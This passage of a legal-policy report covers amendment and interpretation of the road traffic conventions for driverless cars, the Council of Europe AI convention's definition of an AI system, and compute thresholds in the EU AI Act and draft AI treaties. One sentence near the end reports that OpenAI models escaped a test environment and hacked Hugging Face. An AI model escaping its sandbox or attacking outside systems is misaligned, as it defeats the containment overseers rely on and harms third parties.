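The 1949 convention has no such shortcut. Two-thirds of the parties must actively support an amendment, so a government that does not reply counts against it. A text parallel to the 2014 amendment never took effect, and the convention has no counterpart to Article 34 bis. The UK government (2021), which is bound by both treaties, told Parliament that there had "not been pressure" from the parties to change the older one.

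The UK held that both conventions were already flexible enough for automated vehicles and that the 2020 amendment, which added Article 34 bis, was "merely clarificatory". This position was partly a legal precaution. If Article 34 bis changed the law, the 1949 convention, which has no such article, presumably still requires a human driver. Calling the article a clarification let the UK keep reading the 1949 convention as allowing automated vehicles. The United States and Japan have at least as much interest in that reading, because companies in both countries run vehicles with nobody at the wheel.

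Governments that wanted new text also had reasons. In some European countries a treaty ranks above ordinary statutes or has the same force, so a judge could in principle hold a vehicle unlawful because the treaty requires a driver. An uncertain word is therefore a greater legal risk for a ministry there than for one in London, where courts apply acts of Parliament. Even so, Germany's law allowing driverless vehicles in approved areas took effect in July 2021, a year before Article 34 bis. It requires a human to supervise the vehicles remotely.

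The ease of amendment probably explains the choice between amending a treaty and reinterpreting it as much as legal theory does. Governments amended the text when other governments' silence counted as acceptance, and relied on interpretation when an amendment needed dozens of replies. The time each process took also doesn't fit the usual assumption that interpretation is quick and amendment slow.

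| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones count as computer systems | Treaty in force, July 2004 | Committee agrees, March 2006 | 1 year 8 months |
| The same reading as a Guidance Note | March 2006 | December 2012 | 6 years 9 months |
| Note on cross-border access | Group set up, November 2011 | Adopted, December 2014 | 3 years 1 month |
| Protocol on electronic evidence | Group set up, November 2011 | Open for signature, May 2022 | 10 years 6 months, and not in force by spring 2026 |
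| 1968 convention, driver assistance | Adopted, March 2014 | In force, March 2016 | 2 years |
| 1968 convention, Article 34 bis | Adopted, September 2020 | In force, July 2022 | 1 year 10 months |

This comparison makes the road amendments look faster than they were, because it leaves out the years negotiators spent discussing automated driving before each adoption but counts the protocol's time from its first working group. Even so, once governments had agreed on a text, the amendments to the 1968 convention became law in about two years, while the protocol, which each state must ratify, had not become law after four.

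### What Article 34 bis leaves open

Article 34 bis applies only in the territory of the state whose technical rules and traffic law the vehicle meets, so a driverless car that is lawful in one country gains no right to enter another. That is a modest result for a treaty about international traffic, but it explains why so few governments objected.

The article also deals only with the requirement to have a driver. The 1968 convention gives drivers many other duties, such as stopping after an accident and helping the injured, and the article does not settle who must perform them when software is driving. Before Article 34 bis took effect, an expert group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, argued that it could lead to undesirable outcomes, according to a UN vehicle working group's report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle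 rules. The car manufacturers' representative drew the meeting's attention to that passage.

No international court appears to have ruled on the meaning of "driver" in the road conventions or "computer system" in the Budapest Convention. National courts have come closer to defining "driver" under their own traffic laws. In 2018 a Dutch court upheld a fine for a Tesla owner who had held a phone while driving and argued that the car's Autopilot was the driver. The case was simple because Autopilot needed a human to supervise it, and the ruling would not have helped decide who drives a car that has no steering wheel.

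Governments are now trying to settle the remaining questions in a separate treaty on automated vehicles in traffic, meant to complement both conventions. A UN group of experts was still drafting it in 2025 and 2026. Parties to the 1949 convention could join it without amending that convention, and would then have agreed text on automated driving for the first time. But each state would have to accept the new treaty separately, so it might spread as slowly as the protocol on electronic evidence.

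## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its definition of an AI system

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a Council of Europe treaty, like the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents its 46 member governments, adopted it on 17 May 2024, and states began signing it in Vilnius that September. The convention defines an "artificial intelligence system" largely in the OECD's words and contains no numerical threshold.

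The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: fifteen Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from members. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027.

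### Whom it binds and what it leaves out

The convention binds states, not companies. Under Article 3, it covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must address the risks but can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change its declaration at any time. Norway chose the treaty's obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the treaty's obligations through its AI Act.

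The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

The convention's obligations are general. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to a 2020 feasibility study that proposed a framework convention as one option. According to the study, detailed rules for AI could be premature, states would join a general text more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. For the same reasons, the parties will probably have to fill in details later.

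### The definition, piece by piece

Article 2 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system", so a panel of officials following written rules does not qualify. The system's objectives can be "explicit or implicit", so nobody needs to have written them down. The most important condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", because this separates AI from ordinary software. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts AI with simpler programs that only carry out rules people have written. A benefits calculator that multiplies income by a fixed rate is therefore outside the definition, even if a mistake in it harms as many people as a faulty AI model would.

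The convention's definition gives an open list of outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions". These must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", which almost any output can do. The second sentence describes AI systems as varying in their "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" but sets no minimum for either, so a model that never changes after release and needs approval for every step still qualifies.

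According to the explanatory report, the drafters took this definition from the one the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023 to replace its 2019 wording. They valued the OECD's expertise and wanted different international instruments to use the same terms.

| Element | 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems can pursue goals that nobody stated |
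| Input | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives" | Input from people or machines shapes the result |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Content" added | To make clear that generative AI is covered |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Clarity and consistency with other international texts |
| Change over time | Autonomy only | "Adaptiveness after deployment" added | Some systems keep changing after release |

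If a treaty had copied the OECD's 2019 wording, the parties could have made some updates by interpretation but not others. They could probably have agreed that a chatbot's essay counts as a prediction, since a language model writes by predicting the next piece of text. Agreeing that "human-defined objectives" include objectives no human defined would have been much harder, because that reading contradicts the words. For that change, the parties would have needed an amendment only four years after the OECD wrote the text.

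### Copied, not linked

CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the OECD's 2023 text, which the treaty follows almost word for word. The main difference is that outputs "can influence" environments in the OECD's version and "may influence" them in the treaty's, which is unlikely to matter. The treaty does not mention the OECD, so Article 2 will stay the same if the OECD rewords its definition again. The drafters could have referred to the OECD definition "as amended", much as the US Congress accepted future adjustments to the ozone treaty, but then a body outside the treaty could have changed the treaty's scope.

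OECD members might argue, as they do about their tax commentary, that new wording only clarifies what the old words always meant. That argument would be weak here because 13 of the treaty's 21 signatories, including Andorra and Moldova, are not OECD members. A new OECD text could still help a court establish how experts use the term, but it would not be an agreement among the treaty's parties.

The explanatory report also has limited authority. It may help readers understand the treaty, but by its own terms it is not an "authoritative interpretation". It describes the definition as "sufficiently abstract and flexible to stay valid despite future technological developments". It also allows parties to specify the definition further in their own law, as long as they do not narrow its scope. A government could therefore list examples of AI systems in a statute, but it could not exclude, say,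 every system that a human supervises.

### What the Conference of the Parties can do

The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties under Article 23, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces in full. The Conference's purposes include "considering matters and making specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application of this Convention". They also include "considering the possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention" and exchanging information on important technological developments.

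This gives the Conference a clearer basis for interpreting its treaty than the cybercrime committee has, but the Conference can only make recommendations. Article 23 does not make its interpretations binding, unlike NAFTA's provision for interpretations by its ministers. The Council of Europe's web page *The Conference of the Parties* describes the Conference as responsible for the treaty's "modernisation", a word that does not appear in Article 23.

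The negotiators considered a more specific definition in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair of the negotiating committee circulated in July 2023. It covered any algorithmic system "or a combination of such systems", and it allowed the Conference to interpret the definition "in a manner consistent with relevant technological developments". By 18 December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the OECD's wording instead, and its definition contained neither phrase.

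An opponent of a future interpretation could argue that the negotiators rejected the power to make it. They may have, but there is little evidence that they did. The chair had written the July text, and the full committee had not yet discussed it. The negotiators then replaced the whole definition, not just the sentence about the Conference, and they may have thought that sentence unnecessary given the general power to make recommendations. The drafts do not show why the wording changed, and Stoyanova points out that the public records of the plenary sessions do not show what positions states took and that the drafting sessions were confidential.

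The convention is very hard to amend formally. Under Article 28, any party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text, which enters into force thirty days after all parties have accepted it. A single government can therefore block an amendment by doing nothing. This is stricter than the two-thirds requirement that hampered the 1949 road convention. Parties from outside the Council of Europe, such as Japan if it ratifies, would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, though each could refuse to accept an amendment. The treaty has no technical annexes that the parties could change by a faster procedure.

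The convention gives no court jurisdiction over disputes between the parties. Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference. An international court would therefore interpret Article 2 only if the states in dispute agreed to it, or in a case brought under another treaty, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. National courts are more likely to have to interpret it first.

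### Is a team of AI agents one system?

Suppose the convention is in force and a welfare agency uses a team of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One gathers an applicant's records, another estimates the risk of fraud, a third drafts the decision and a fourth assigns the work. Each is probably already an AI system. The Conference then adopts a decision that a team of agents working on a shared task is also one "artificial intelligence system".

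This would matter because several duties depend on what counts as a system. Article 16 calls for testing, where appropriate, before a system's first use and when somebody significantly modifies it. Article 14 requires governments to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented, and that affected people get enough of it to contest decisions. If the agency's four agents counted only as separate systems, it could test each one alone and never check how they behave together. It could also replace one agent and claim that the other three were unmodified.

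Article 2 can be read to treat the team of agents as one AI system. In ordinary English, a "system" is often a set of parts that work together, and nothing in the article limits it to one program or one model. The team receives input, infers how to produce an output and influences the applicant's life. The treaty's aim of making AI activities "fully consistent with human rights" also supports a reading that covers harm arising from the agents' interaction. The best evidence against this reading is that the negotiators dropped the phrase "a combination of such systems", which appeared in the July 2023 draft. But they dropped it by adopting a different definition, and "system" is broad enough to include combinations.

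Treating a team of agents as one system becomes less natural as the team becomes looser. When two companies' agents bargain over a price, they exchange messages and affect each other, but they have opposing goals and separate operators. Calling them one system would stretch the word almost to the point of covering any market in which software trades. The parties would do better to limit the decision to agents that one organisation deploys for a common purpose. They should also state that each agent remains an AI system in its own right. Otherwise a supplier could argue that its agent is only a component, which would weaken the protection the decision was meant to extend.

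The decision needs to state that the parties understand Article 2 in this way, because a text that only encourages governments to consider interactions between agents would look like policy advice. Even a "recommendation" under Article 23 could express a subsequent agreement if all the parties accepted its substance. The convention requires the Conference to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force, but it does not specify how the Conference must adopt recommendations. If the rules allowed a majority to adopt them, a divided vote would not show that all the parties agreed, which was the problem under the whaling convention.

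One open objection would therefore prevent a subsequent agreement. The decision could still count as supplementary practice, and the other parties could still treat agent teams as single systems in their own law, since Article 22 lets any party grant wider protection than the treaty requires. The objection would mainly prevent the supporters from claiming that the objector had the same duty, so it would do less damage here than in a treaty on trade or arms, where one state's different reading can directly defeat another's purpose.

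A party that disliked the decision could also leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice. If it had declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, it could amend that declaration and take "other appropriate measures" instead. It could not make a reservation to the definition, because Article 34 allows only one kind, for federal states.

An absent party's position would depend on what it knew. Its silence would look like acceptance if the secretariat had circulated the draft decision in good time and invited comments, but would prove little if the Conference had added the decision on the last day of the meeting. The safest course would be to send the text to every party afterwards and set a date for objections. The treaty does not provide for this, but the Conference could put it in its rules of procedure.

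Agreement may be easiest at the early meetings, because the first Conference could have as few as five members. Signatories that had not ratified would have no say, since only parties can make a subsequent agreement. States that join later could read the decision first, as new members of the cybercrime convention can read its committee's guidance notes. But five parties would have settled a meaning for perhaps fifty. The United States, for example, could declare when it ratified that it understood "system" differently, which would make it harder to maintain that all parties agree.

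### In front of a national judge

Suppose an applicant loses her benefits and asks a court to make the welfare agency hand over documentation for the whole team of agents. In many countries the judge would apply a national statute, because the convention leaves each party to implement it through its own laws and measures. The Conference's decision would help only indirectly, as evidence of what the treaty implemented by the statute means.

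The methyl bromide ruling suggests that US courts would not treat the decision as law if the United States ratified the convention. They could still consult it, since it would clarify "system", a word already in the convention whose scope is uncertain. German tax judges asked whether a treaty's wording supported an agreed reading, and a court using their test would probably accept a team of agents as a system. In the EU, the dispute would depend mostly on the AI Act, whose definition resembles the convention's. The decision would not change the act, but EU courts try to read EU law consistently with treaties that bind the EU.

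The applicant might win even without the Conference's decision. Article 14 already calls for enough information to contest a decision made or "substantially informed by the use of the system". If the fraud score shaped the outcome, the agency would have to explain the score, which would be hard to do without describing where it came from and how the other agents used it. With the Conference's reading, she would not have to make this argument. The reading would help most in cases about testing, where no affected person has yet complained.

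### A number the treaty does not contain

Article 16 requires measures that are "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate" and take account of "the severity and probability of potential impacts", but it contains no figures. Suppose the Conference tries to add a risk threshold by deciding that a system which helps to decide more than a million individual cases a year is high-risk, and that governments must require testing before its first use.

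The strongest legal basis for this is Article 16(2)(g), which calls for testing "where appropriate". WTO ministers set six months as the normal length of a "reasonable interval", and the Appellate Body accepted that figure as a subsequent agreement. The parties could similarly agree that testing is normally appropriate above a million cases. A government could still show that testing was unnecessary for a particular system above that threshold, or necessary for a smaller one. With that flexibility, the number helps to apply the treaty's existing words.

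An absolute duty to test would be much closer to modifying the treaty, because it would remove the judgement that "where appropriate" leaves to each party. Exempting systems that handle fewer than a million cases from safeguards would go further still, because Article 16 requires governments to address the risks of AI systems in general, and a small system that decides asylum claims can do severe harm. Even if all the parties agreed to that exemption, they would struggle to present it as an interpretation.

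A threshold based on the number of people affected has some connection to "severity", so a court could see how the parties reached it. A threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has much less support in the text. Article 16 directs governments to consider the "context and intended use" of a system, and training compute does not measure either, since the same model can recommend films or rank asylum claims.

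It would also be hard to argue that the drafters left out a threshold by accident. Stoyanova attributes the absence of risk categories to the treaty being more abstract than the EU's approach, and argues that this does not necessarily weaken the treaty's obligations. On her account, the lack of a threshold is part of the design. A judge who followed the methyl bromide ruling would ask whether the decision clarified an ambiguous term or added a detail that the treaty lacked, and would probably find that a fixed threshold added one.

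The parties have better ways to adopt a binding numerical threshold. The preamble mentions possible "further instruments" on specific issues, and a protocol could set a threshold and a procedure for adjusting it. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as a two-step process in which states first accept underspecified obligations and later specify them through protocols. A protocol respects consent more clearly than reinterpretation does, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. If the threshold does not need to be enforced, the parties could publish guidance instead.

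### Is the definition broad enough already?

The drafters thought a flexible definition would not need much updating. Stoyanova reports that others consider the treaty's definition relatively wide and likely to keep up with technology, although the older of the two works she cites, from 2022, is about the EU's proposed law and predates the treaty's definition. She also expects the Conference's work to help with interpretation. Both expectations can hold, because a broad definition can cover new systems without an update and still leave it unclear where one system ends and another begins.

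The argument that a broad definition will stay current is convincing for new kinds of model, because the definition does not depend on a particular technique and would almost certainly cover a successor to today's language models. It is less convincing for the treaty as a whole. The duties attached to the definition can still be vague, and governments can agree that something is an AI system without agreeing what they must do about it.

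CircleID's *The World's First Treaty on AI* (2024) raises this problem for risk assessment. It describes the convention's guidance as high-level and notes that states need not align their assessments beyond the treaty's own requirements, even with the non-binding methodology planned to support it. This casts doubt on how coherently the parties will act. The criticism is not directly about Article 2, but the same reasoning applies there. If each government specifies the definition in its own statute, Article 2 would not need updating, but national ministries and courts would have to settle the argument over agent teams and might reach different answers.

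The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, was more hopeful about the Conference. In a report on the draft treaty, one of its committees regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and expected "a dynamic interpretation by the future Conference of the Parties" to help bring advances over time. The Conference could develop what counts as an "appropriate" measure for private companies. But interpretation could not remove the choice that Article 3 gives each government, because the negotiators wrote both options into the text.

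The research exclusion may need interpretation before the definition does. A company can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. Some would call that research on a system "not yet made available for use", while others would say that the company's employees are already using it. The definition doesn't settle this, because the model is an AI system either way. The Conference could agree that internal use counts once a model is used for real work, which would fit the text, but a government that wants to protect its AI companies would have reason to object.

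## Computing thresholds in the EU AI Act and in draft AI treaties

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains no numbers, so its parties would struggle to interpret it as setting a computing threshold. The EU's AI Act has included one since 2024, and several groups have published draft treaties that would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing. But these limits start to go out of date almost at once.

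### Why a number dates faster than a word

Courts have read generic words such as "comercio" to cover new things, but a threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed even as the danger it corresponds to changes. Drafters use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training it.

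Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e each year. (Here e is a measured rate, not the mathematical constant 2.718.) A limit meant to hold capability constant has to fall at the same rate. If it starts at T0, then after t years it should be:

T(t) = T0 / e^t

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put e, the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year, at 3. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To keep the ban equally strict, the parties would have to lower the limit to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. If they left it unchanged for four years, a developer could get from a lawful run what takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, which would make the limit 81 times looser in effect.

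The rate is quite uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of e from 3 to 60. The table shows what a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need to become for three values of e in that range.

| Years | e = 3 | e = 10 | e = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
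| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The rate in the highest estimate probably can't last. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second and would reach the last figure in under 80 minutes. But even at the lowest estimate, the limit falls by a factor of ten in about two years.

Progress is also uneven. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty would itself affect e. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need computing power to develop and test better algorithms, so a cap on compute may slow the progress that makes the cap outdated. Scher and colleagues would also ban some of the research.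 The parties therefore couldn't simply keep using a rate measured before the treaty.

### When the limit has to rise

All of this assumes that the limit should hold capability constant. A regulator may instead want to catch only the leading models, whatever they can do at the time. The limit then has to rise with the amount of computing that leading developers use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this amount has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. At that rate, a threshold that caught only the leading models at 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years. A threshold meant to hold capability constant would instead have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24, if e is 3. The first figure is 144 times the second, so parties need to agree on the purpose of their threshold before they can decide whether to raise or lower it.

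Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an agreement can succeed by governing the frontier as it moves, without keeping a fixed threshold. They reason that better algorithms also help whoever trains the largest models, so developers with the most computing power should stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones.

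Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will keep up. They suggest that biological weapons may be a case where attacking is cheap and defending is infeasible. If they are right, a model that could help someone build such a weapon stays dangerous after better models exist, and the computing limit has to fall. A panel that measures algorithmic progress can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the balance between attack and defence.

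### The EU's 10^25

The AI Act is EU legislation, not a treaty. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted it by majority, and it applies directly in every member state, including any that voted against it. Governments accepted this kind of lawmaking when they ratified the EU's founding treaties, but a new AI treaty would have to create such powers itself. The act is still a working example of a computing threshold with an update procedure.

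Article 51 covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on other criteria. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage here than it would in a treaty that bans everything above it.

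The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 explain how to count the computation used in training. The Commission issued them partly to answer companies' complaints about the burden of the act, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). One method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in use. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on the continued training of frontier models, gives an example in which 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 per cent of a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The figure for the developer's largest model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

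That total was 2.2 times what the developer would have got by assuming 30 per cent use throughout. The difference doesn't matter when the total is a twentieth of the threshold, but near the threshold it could decide whether the stricter duties apply. The Commission relies on figures that developers report themselves.

The act doesn't specify how much training makes a model general-purpose, so the Commission's guidelines give an indicative test of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video. The consultation draft three months earlier had suggested 10^22. The Commission was able to raise the figure tenfold without anyone's approval because guidelines don't bind the courts, much as the OECD was able to add a 50 per cent figure for home offices to its commentary.

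### How the Commission can change it

To change the 10^25 threshold, the Commission needs a delegated act, which lets it alter non-essential parts of a law when that law gives it the power to. Under Article 51(3), it must use this power "when necessary" for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". It must first consult experts from every member state. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so no single government can block the change. According to *Article 97* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, the power runs for renewable five-year periods, and either the Parliament or the Council can revoke it.

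This is faster than legislating. The EU took more than three years to get from the first draft of the act to the final text, according to a Cambridge University Press note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. But the computing behind leading models can double during even a six-month wait, and the Commission has not yet started the procedure.

By July 2025, France and Germany had been pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but played down work on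 the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

The EU amended the act that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it mostly gave Brussels more time. According to the Council of the EU's text, it also gave the Commission a new delegated power to limit high-risk requirements where product safety laws already give equivalent protection. But the National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, and the text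 of the act as of 27 July 2026, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

The EU AI Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, and the Commission started enforcing them with a computing threshold from 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, and review it periodically. At the growth rate the paper reports, a tenfold increase makes up for only about twenty months of growth.

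The act is also ambiguous about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to update it. Algorithmic improvements make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. Cheaper computing lets more developers pass a fixed threshold, which is an argument for raising it if the aim is to cover only the leading developers. The act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the better reading is that the threshold should rise with the frontier. A Commission worried about biological misuse could still find some support in the text for lowering it.

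Probably no one could force the Commission to act. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that legislation set a deadline. The AI Act requires the Commission to act only "when necessary", which gives it much more discretion.

### What the Commission may not change

The EU's founding treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. In 2012, the Court of Justice explained that these are the political choices that require weighing conflicting interests, and annulled rules for patrolling the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted without the Parliament's full involvement. The limit also applies to technical measures. In 2018, the General Court struck down the Commission's energy labels for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson complained that the tests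 used empty machines. The legislature had wanted labels to reflect energy consumption during use, and the Commission could not drop that aim.

An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably survive such a challenge, because the Parliament and the Council provided for the threshold to be updated. A threshold so high that no model reached it would be much harder to defend, since it would in effect abolish the duties on systemic risk. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold in response to technological developments, but not to relieve French and German companies. The Commission would therefore need to justify an increase on technical grounds, even if governments wanted it for economic reasons.

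The Commission's first draft of the Act, proposed in April 2021, also included a procedure for updating the definition of an AI system. It defined AI as software built with any of the techniques listed in an annex, and it let the Commission add techniques by delegated act. The annex covered machine learning and logic-based programs, but also "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods", which would have included a lot of ordinary software. In its December 2022 position, the Council deleted the annex and the power to amend it because it wanted criteria clear enough to separate AI from simpler programs. The final act uses wording close to the OECD's, which describes what a system does rather than how it is built.

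A list of techniques needs a new entry whenever researchers invent one, so dropping the list removed most of the need for updates. It also avoided a legal problem, because the definition determines whom the act binds, and a power to extend it would have come close to a power over an essential element. The legislature therefore kept a power to update the computing threshold but not the definition of AI.

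The Commission can still influence the definition through guidelines, which it issued in February 2025. They divide the definition into seven elements and exclude some simple programs, including basic data processing and systems that predict with an elementary statistical rule. The exclusions are sensible, but some are hard to derive from the definition's wording. For example, a program that fits a line through past sales to predict next month's infers an output from its input. The guidelines wouldn't protect a company that relied on such an exclusion if the Court of Justice read the definition more literally.

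Even an up-to-date threshold would miss some models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways for a developer to reach frontier capability below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using far more computing to run the model than to train it. The act attaches no duty to the computing used to run a model. It also generally exempts testing before release. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, that exemption left enforcement over the breach unclear, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission can't close either gap by changing the 10^25 threshold. It would need new indicators, which Article 51(3) also allows, or new legislation.

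### The limits in draft treaties

Several groups have proposed computing limits for an international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One is by Scher and colleagues, and the others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

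| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 operations a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 operations a second |

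The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about six years of algorithmic progress if e is 3. Scher and colleagues set their figure below the compute used to train the leading open models of 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), to leave a margin for better algorithms. Aguirre's 10^27 is more than 300 times DeepSeek-V3's total, so his ban would allow much larger models under licence. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues may make their proposal look stricter than it is, since they call 10^25 an "initial ceiling" but say that crossing it would lead to closer scrutiny.

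All of these thresholds are somewhat provisional, and Scher and colleagues call theirs guesses that need further study. The clause for updating a threshold is therefore at least as important as the starting figure, and Scher and colleagues' is the most detailed.

One draft treaty sets up a technical body under a Director-General and an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The technical body can propose changes to definitions and limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either member can veto it. The change also binds the other parties, which have no vote.

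Another draft treaty against superintelligence makes technical changes easier. Its technical secretariat can alter definitions and methods of implementation with the support of a majority of the executive council, so no single member can block a change. Changes to the purpose of an article or to the voting rules need a formal amendment, which every party must accept. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Unlike in the chemical weapons treaty, a single objection is enough to defeat the amendment.

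### Experts or governments

The main argument for giving experts the power is speed. A new technique could cut the compute needed for a dangerous model several times over in a few months, perhaps with little warning, and diplomats rarely agree on anything that fast. The technical body would also know more than most governments, because under Scher and colleagues' draft it would inspect the code and data of every training run above 10^22 FLOP. It could therefore see algorithms improving and estimate e directly. The Montreal Protocol's parties wanted a way to tighten limits without ratification even though no ozone-depleting chemical was becoming three times more harmful each year.

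But choosing a limit involves value judgments as well as measurement. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU's delegated acts as a model for updating, but admit that this leaves open how an expert panel would pick the new number. The panel could estimate how capable a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be, but that estimate would not determine how much medical research a government should give up to avoid a one per cent risk of disaster. The EU's Court of Justice would probably treat that as a political choice reserved for the legislature.

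Lowering a limit also means that inspectors need access to more places and businesses, because smaller sites can then exceed it. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, and 1,000 would need about twelve days. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect a site with 10,000 such chips, while one with 1,000 looks much like any building with a large air-conditioning system. A government that agreed to inspections of a few dozen data centres might reasonably want another say before they extend to universities and office buildings.

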